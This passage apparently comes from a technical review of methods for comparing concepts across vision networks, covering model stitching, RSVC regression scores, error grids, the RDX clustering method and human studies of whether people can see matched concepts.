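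The benchmark suggests that good regression scores in RSVC don't guarantee that we can edit two networks in the same way. If network 2's neurons predict "tail" perfectly, we can read the tail from network 2, but its dictionary may not have one concept that we can switch off to remove it. A high MCS with a one-to-one partner at least gives us a candidate, which we would still have to test.

### Joining two networks with a learned layer

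Model stitching replaces more than one concept. It connects the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver, through a small trainable layer that is usually linear. The two networks stay fixed while this layer is trained. If the combined network is as accurate as the receiver alone, researchers have often concluded that the two networks capture similar information.

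Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this conclusion doesn't follow. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They then fed colour patches to the colour network and stitched it to the digit network, training the stitch to turn each colour into a particular digit. The combined network was 100% accurate, though none of the patches contained a digit. The digit network alone was 99% accurate on digits.

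They even replaced the sender with random noise. For each class they drew one random vector and added noise to it to produce the "activations" of individual images. The later layers of an ImageNet network classified these with 100% accuracy after stitching, while the full network's accuracy on real photographs was 76%. In another case, the first layers of an ImageNet network, given photographs from ten classes, worked with the final classifier of a network trained on birdsong.

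Smith and colleagues think the stitches work because the activations form well-separated clusters. If the sender has one cluster for each class and the receiver has learned to distinguish the same number of clusters, a linear map can often send each of the sender's clusters to a different one of the receiver's, whatever the clusters represent. In support of this, accuracy fell when they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap. A failed stitch is hard to interpret too, since there may be no good linear map or training may not have found it.

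A common response is direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations instead of training it for correct answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends this as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing outputs. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes an earlier finding that stitches trained for correct answers can produce activations unlike any the receiver normally has, and that direct matching is often more reliable for analysis.

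### How far the objection reaches concept regression

Concept regression is a form of direct matching, since the linear map has to reproduce coefficients without feedback from a classifier. It also works within one class at a time, which rules out the trick with noise. Among bluejay images, the noise has only one cluster and contains no information about which patch shows a tail, so the expected correlation on new images is zero.

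Because RSVC fits a separate map for each class, a map can't score well just by predicting the category, as a single map for all classes could. In the survey by Mahner and colleagues, about 78% of the variation in the most universal dimensions was between categories, so features that encoded only the category and were otherwise noise could in principle predict such a dimension with a correlation of √0.78, or 0.88.

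RSVC also avoids one problem with failed stitches, which is that training may have got stuck. For a given penalty, the lasso has a single lowest error, and standard software finds it reliably. A low score can still come from the penalty or from too little data.

The objection does apply when two cues occur together. Suppose network 1 has a concept for beak shape, and network 2 has only a neuron for orange. If every beak in the images is orange and nothing else is, the neuron predicts the concept perfectly. Making the map sparse doesn't help, because it needs only one neuron. MCS would make the same error if orange were a concept in network 2's dictionary. The replacement test wouldn't reveal the error either, because the predicted coefficients are correct on these images.

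In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one ResNet-18 on small photographs and another on the same photographs with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. The second network relied on the pixels so heavily that it was barely better than chance without them. When the stitch was trained on images with the pixels, joining the two networks at a deep layer still gave nearly the receiver's usual outputs, even with direct matching. These stitches covered all classes at once, so class clusters probably helped, and the result may be weaker within one class.

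The pink square in RSVC's experiment was an easier case because it appeared at random positions, so no other feature could reliably stand in for it. A harder version would always put the square next to the beak and check whether a network that had learned only beaks could "predict" the square.

To fix this, Athanasiadis and colleagues train the stitch on artificial images and test it on real ones. They make each artificial image by adjusting random noise until the sender's activations are almost the same as for a real photograph, though the two may look nothing alike to a person. If the receiver depends on something that the sender does not use, it will respond differently to the artificial image than to the photograph, and the stitch will learn the wrong map. With this method, agreement between the two networks that used different cues fell to chance.

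We could adapt this to RSVC by making artificial patches that network 2 can't distinguish from real beaks, and then computing network 1's beak coefficient for them. If network 2 detects only orange, some of these patches will be orange but not beak-shaped, and the coefficient will drop for those patches. An easier way to separate color from shape would be to use photographs of grey beaks and orange leaves.

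## Whether people can see the difference a score reports

When a score is low, a user needs pictures that show what one network represents and the other doesn't. The regression and correlation scores lead to different pictures, and both kinds are harder to read than a score.

### Why the highest-scoring images can hide a difference

The usual way to show a concept is a grid of the patches with the largest coefficients. Very similar concepts will have grids that look alike, but the grids of very different concepts can also look alike, because a grid leaves out almost all of the patches.

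For example, suppose two concepts both have a strength of 3 on the same eight patches out of 800. Each concept has a strength of 2 on half of the other 792 patches and 0 on the rest, and the halves with strength 2 overlap only as much as we would expect by chance. The grids of the top eight patches are identical, but the correlation between the concepts is 0.04.

The correlation can also be high despite this disagreement. If the eight shared patches had a strength of 20 instead of 3, the correlation would be 0.78, even though the concepts would still agree on the other 792 patches only by chance. A rank correlation would stay low. Since Kondapaneni and colleagues got very similar results with ranks, such extreme cases are probably rare in their data.

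Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that regression makes shared top images more likely, because the lasso minimises squared error. If every prediction were half the true value, a patch with a coefficient of 10 would add 25 to the total error, while one with a coefficient of 1 would add only 0.25. The fit therefore favours weights that predict the strongest patches well, even if they predict the rest poorly.

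### Showing the errors in both directions

For concepts with low scores, RSVC uses three grids instead of one. The first contains the patches with the highest true coefficients. The second contains under-predicted patches, where the true coefficient is furthest above the prediction from the other network. The third contains over-predicted patches, where the prediction is furthest above the true coefficient. Here are some invented values for a bluejay's tail:

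| Patch | True coefficient | Predicted coefficient | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail in close-up | 5.0 | 4.0 | Highest |
| Tail half hidden by a leaf | 3.0 | 0.6 | Under-predicted |
| Blue wing | 0.2 | 2.5 | Over-predicted |
| Sky | 0.0 | 0.1 | None |

Each grid takes at most one patch from any photograph, so patches of a single bird can't fill it. Kondapaneni and colleagues also keep the ten highest-scoring images out of the other two grids. Otherwise the second grid would often repeat the first, because the lasso shrinks coefficients and tends to underestimate the largest ones most.

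This rule only partly solves the problem. If a least-squares prediction has a correlation of r with a concept, the amount by which it falls short has a correlation of √(1 − r²) with the concept, which is 0.8 for r = 0.6. The under-predicted grid of a poorly predicted concept will therefore mostly contain more examples of the concept, whatever the reason for the poor prediction. The over-predicted grid is more informative because it shows where the map wrongly predicts the concept, such as on plain background in the pink-square experiment.

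### Hands lifting barbells

The main example in the RSVC paper is a ResNet-50 concept for the class "barbell". Its highest-scoring patches show hands and arms lifting barbells, often with the uprights of a squat rack visible. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried to predict this concept from the activations of the small transformer, ViT-S. The predictions were too low for patches with hands, people and squat racks, and too high for patches dominated by weight plates or other gym equipment. They conclude that the ViT-S does not represent the specific concept of hands lifting barbells.

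The under-predicted patches add little to this argument, since we would expect them to resemble the concept anyway. The weight plates are better evidence because they suggest that the map had to rely on features for equipment, which are active whether or not anyone is lifting it.

However, the ViT-S could still have one feature for hands and another for weights. Suppose each is present in a random half of the patches, and the ResNet-50 concept has a coefficient of 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A linear map can add the two features, but it can't require them to occur together:

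| Patch | True coefficient | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and weights | 1 | 0.75 |
| Weights only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hands only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | -0.25 |

Weights without hands would then appear among the over-predicted patches, as they do in the real example. The correlation would be 0.82, so a real concept with this problem would not necessarily score very low. The display therefore supports the conclusion that the ViT-S has no linear feature for the combination, though the network may well represent both parts.

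### Why a matched pair gives less to look at

Regression produces this display directly because it predicts a coefficient for every patch in the same units as the true one. Subtracting one from the other and sorting the patches by the difference fills the second and third grids.

The correlation score instead gives us two concepts with different units. A user can compare the highest-scoring patches of each, but the two grids may again look identical. If the correlation is low, the best match may be an unrelated concept that happened to correlate slightly better than the others. Its grid then shows that concept, which may have nothing to do with what the second network lacks.

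If we converted the second concept into the units of the first, as in the replacement test, and subtracted, the resulting pictures would show how two dictionary entries differ, which is not necessarily how the networks differ. In the example of ears and snouts, the snout patches would appear among the under-predicted ones, and a user might conclude that network 2 doesn't respond to snouts, even though its dictionary has a separate concept for them.

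### How far the published examples go

Kondapaneni and colleagues interpret several other concepts in the same way, including these:

| Class | Concept from | Predicted from | Highest-scoring patches | Over-predicted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rugby ball | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | Players' arms with the ball | Close-ups of balls, players' legs |
| Grey whale | ViT-L | ViT-S | Whales level with the surface | Whales raising their heads or tails |
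| Bluejay | DINO | MAE | Tails | No clear pattern |

The examples are plausible, but Kondapaneni and colleagues selected them, so we can't infer from them how often the three grids reveal a difference that a person can describe. Even some of the concepts they picked for being easy to interpret were hard to interpret. One, from the network trained on birds and cars, responded to features common to Mercedes cars, but the researchers found it hard to say how the other network's predictions differed. Many low-scoring concepts may be even harder to interpret, because people in the survey by Mahner and colleagues could rarely name the least universal dimensions.

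Kondapaneni and colleagues checked their own descriptions by giving ChatGPT-4o the highest-scoring and over-predicted grids for six concepts. They asked it to describe each grid in a sentence, name a similarity and a difference, and judge whether the two grids conveyed different meanings. For the barbell, ChatGPT-4o described people lifting weights in the first grid and mostly equipment, with few people, in the second. This closely matched the researchers' description, and its descriptions for the other five concepts were also fairly similar to theirs.

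For the ViT-S concept of mixed fruit, ChatGPT-4o's description was arguably more specific than that of Kondapaneni and colleagues, who wrote that the ResNet-50 seems to ignore mixed fruit entirely. ChatGPT-4o noted that the over-predicted grid contained only strawberries, which suggests that the map had used a strawberry feature as a substitute.

ChatGPT-4o's agreement with the researchers makes it less likely that they saw only what they hoped to see. The agreement doesn't test their conclusions about the networks, because ChatGPT-4o was given only pictures. ChatGPT-4o also judged the two grids to be different in all six cases, and there was no control with grids from a well-predicted concept, so we can't tell whether it would ever have answered "no".

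### When separately extracted concepts look alike

In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni and the same two colleagues later criticised the whole approach of extracting concepts from each network separately. They also tried other extraction methods on the digit networks with accuracies of 94% and 98%, whose NMF grids had looked the same. K-means gave indistinguishable grids too. Sparse autoencoders gave different but misleading grids. The weaker network's grids contained mostly 3s, while one of the stronger network's mixed 5s and 8s, so a user might have taken the weaker network for the better one.

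On the project's web page, Kondapaneni and colleagues present this as a game in which the reader guesses which network each grid came from. They also plot the coefficients that the grids leave out. Each network has an NMF concept that is strongest for 5s, but the weaker network's concept is more active on 3s and 8s.

A second experiment used bird photographs and a concept bottleneck model, which scores each image on human-defined attributes and then uses these scores to identify the species. The full version had 112 attributes. Kondapaneni and colleagues deleted the score for "spotted wing" from a copy and tried to recover this known difference. A variant of NMF produced five concepts for each version, such as yellow birds, seabirds and black birds. The two sets of grids looked the same, and none related to spotted wings.

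This is a hard test for any small dictionary. The two versions still share 111 of 112 scores, so a factorisation with five concepts is unlikely to use one for a single attribute. RSVC's scores would probably be high here too, because both kinds of score depend only on the concepts in the dictionaries. A regression can't detect that spotted wings are missing if no concept for them was extracted.

The digit experiment is a weaker objection to RSVC, which does not rely on the highest-scoring images alone. RSVC's over-predicted grid could show the 3s and 8s that the weaker network confuses with 5s, but Kondapaneni and colleagues did not test this. Their baselines were sparse autoencoders, two forms of NMF, principal component analysis and k-means. They discuss RSVC only as earlier work, and object that its separately extracted concepts partly overlap, which makes them hard to interpret.

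### Grouping images by how the networks disagree

Their alternative, RDX, looks for groups of images that are close together in network A and far apart in network B, then repeats the search with the networks swapped. It doesn't use a dictionary.

The first step is to measure the distance between every two images in each network. Since the networks have different scales, RDX replaces distances with ranks, so an image's nearest neighbour has a rank of 1, the next a rank of 2, and so on. It then compares the ranks of each pair of images:

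difference = tanh(γ × (rank in A − rank in B) / smaller of the two ranks)

The function tanh keeps the result between -1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches these limits. Dividing by the smaller rank gives priority to images that are close together in at least one network. With γ = 0.1, a pair with rank 1 in A and 101 in B gets a difference of almost exactly -1. A pair with ranks 500 and 600 gets only -0.02, although its ranks also differ by 100.

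RDX next converts each difference into an affinity, exp(−5 × difference). The first pair has an affinity of about 148 and the second about 1.1. A standard clustering method then finds groups of images with high affinities, and RDX shows nine images from each group.

In the bird experiment, these grids revealed the deleted attribute. The version without it mixed spotted-winged birds with other birds, while the full version kept most of the spotted-winged birds together. RDX also recovered known differences between digit networks, such as whether a network had learned to treat upside-down digits as separate classes. In several of these tests, at most two of the six grids from k-means or NMF related to the known difference.

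An optional first step linearly transforms one network's activations to make them as similar as possible to the other's. When Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two versions of CLIP on photographs of maple trees, one group of trees in autumn colours appeared only when they skipped this step. Both networks could represent the group, but it was prominent in only one. The distinction resembles the one between RSVC's scores, because the regression score also ignores differences that a linear map can remove.

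### How much the success measure establishes

Kondapaneni and colleagues evaluate a grid by its binary success rate, the share of image pairs that are closer together in A than in B. A grid of nine images has 36 pairs, so if 30 of them are closer in A, the rate is 0.83. RDX scored higher than the baselines throughout.

This comparison favours RDX because RDX chooses images for almost the same property that the measure scores. The other methods choose images that represent a concept in one network, without using the second network. The researchers also set γ to the value with the best success rate on one comparison from each group of experiments. The tests with known differences are therefore more convincing than the success rates.

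A high rate doesn't guarantee a useful grid either. Kondapaneni and colleagues used two versions of RDX, with similar success rates, to compare a normal digit network with one trained to treat 3s and 5s as the same digit. In one direction, all three grids from the first version showed neatly grouped 3s, as expected, but only one of the three from the second did. They recommend using the measure only as a proxy and always looking at the pictures as well.

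Differences that people can see may also have little effect on accuracy. For the maples, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a classifier on each version of CLIP. On one grid of mostly silver maples, the version fine-tuned on nature photographs identified eight of nine images correctly and the original identified four. But on two other grids, where the networks seemed to treat autumn leaves differently, both classifiers did reasonably well.

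RDX's memory use also grows with the square of the number of images, and the researchers tested it on at most about 5,000. It divides gradual properties such as roundness into separate groups. It returns a preset number of groups, so it would presumably produce grids even for two networks that differ only in their random initialization. Unlike RSVC, it doesn't score how well one network represents a particular concept of the other.

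### Asking people which concepts match

None of these experiments measured whether ordinary users could read the grids. Dhimoila and colleagues ran a human study, but it tested their own benchmark for aligned sparse autoencoders, not RSVC's scores.

Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers, completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, a volunteer saw the highest-scoring images for a concept in one network and two sets of images from another network. One set came from the concept with the same number, its intended counterpart, and the other came from a random concept. The volunteer clicked the set that looked more similar to the first network's images, so guessing would be right half the time.

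Every concept had to support an accurate classifier in its own network. The three conditions differed in how the autoencoders were trained and whether the classifier still worked in the second network:

| Condition | Training | Accuracy in the second network | Volunteers chose the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No alignment | Not used for selection | 51.7% |
| Aligned, bad | Alignment | Below 0.2 | 58.6% |
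| Aligned, good | Alignment | Above 0.9 | 66.5% |

The odds of choosing the counterpart were 1.50 times as high for good concepts as for bad ones (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81), and 2.75 times as high as for the control (2.27 to 3.34). These odds ratios come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between volunteers and between concepts. Odds ratios calculated directly from the percentages in the table are only 1.40 and 1.85, partly because concepts varied greatly in difficulty and averaging over easy and hard ones pulls an odds ratio toward 1.

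The larger ratio, 2.75, mainly shows that people did better than guessing. The numbering is arbitrary without alignment training, so the "counterpart" in the control was effectively another random concept. The ratio of 1.50 is more relevant because it compares concepts that had high alignment scores on the benchmark to concepts that had low ones.

Even for the good concepts, the volunteers preferred a random concept in a third of the trials. Recognising the match in a third of the trials and guessing in the rest would have given the same success rate. A benchmark's scores can therefore agree with human judgement on average even when many of its best matches are not obvious to people.

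The task also used only the highest-scoring images, so it could show that two concepts look alike to people, but not that the concepts agree on the remaining images. A similar study of RSVC could show people matched concepts with correlations of, say, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For regression, a better study would show people the three grids and ask them to guess for which new patches the prediction will be too high.

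Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used a related task for single networks in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* Participants saw images that illustrated a sparse autoencoder concept, with maps of the important regions, and had to predict where the concept would be active in a new image. Concepts from self-supervised and foundation models were consistently harder to predict than those from supervised models. A user comparing a supervised network with a self-supervised one may therefore find it easier to see what the self-supervised network lacks than what the supervised one lacks, even if the scores are the same in both directions.
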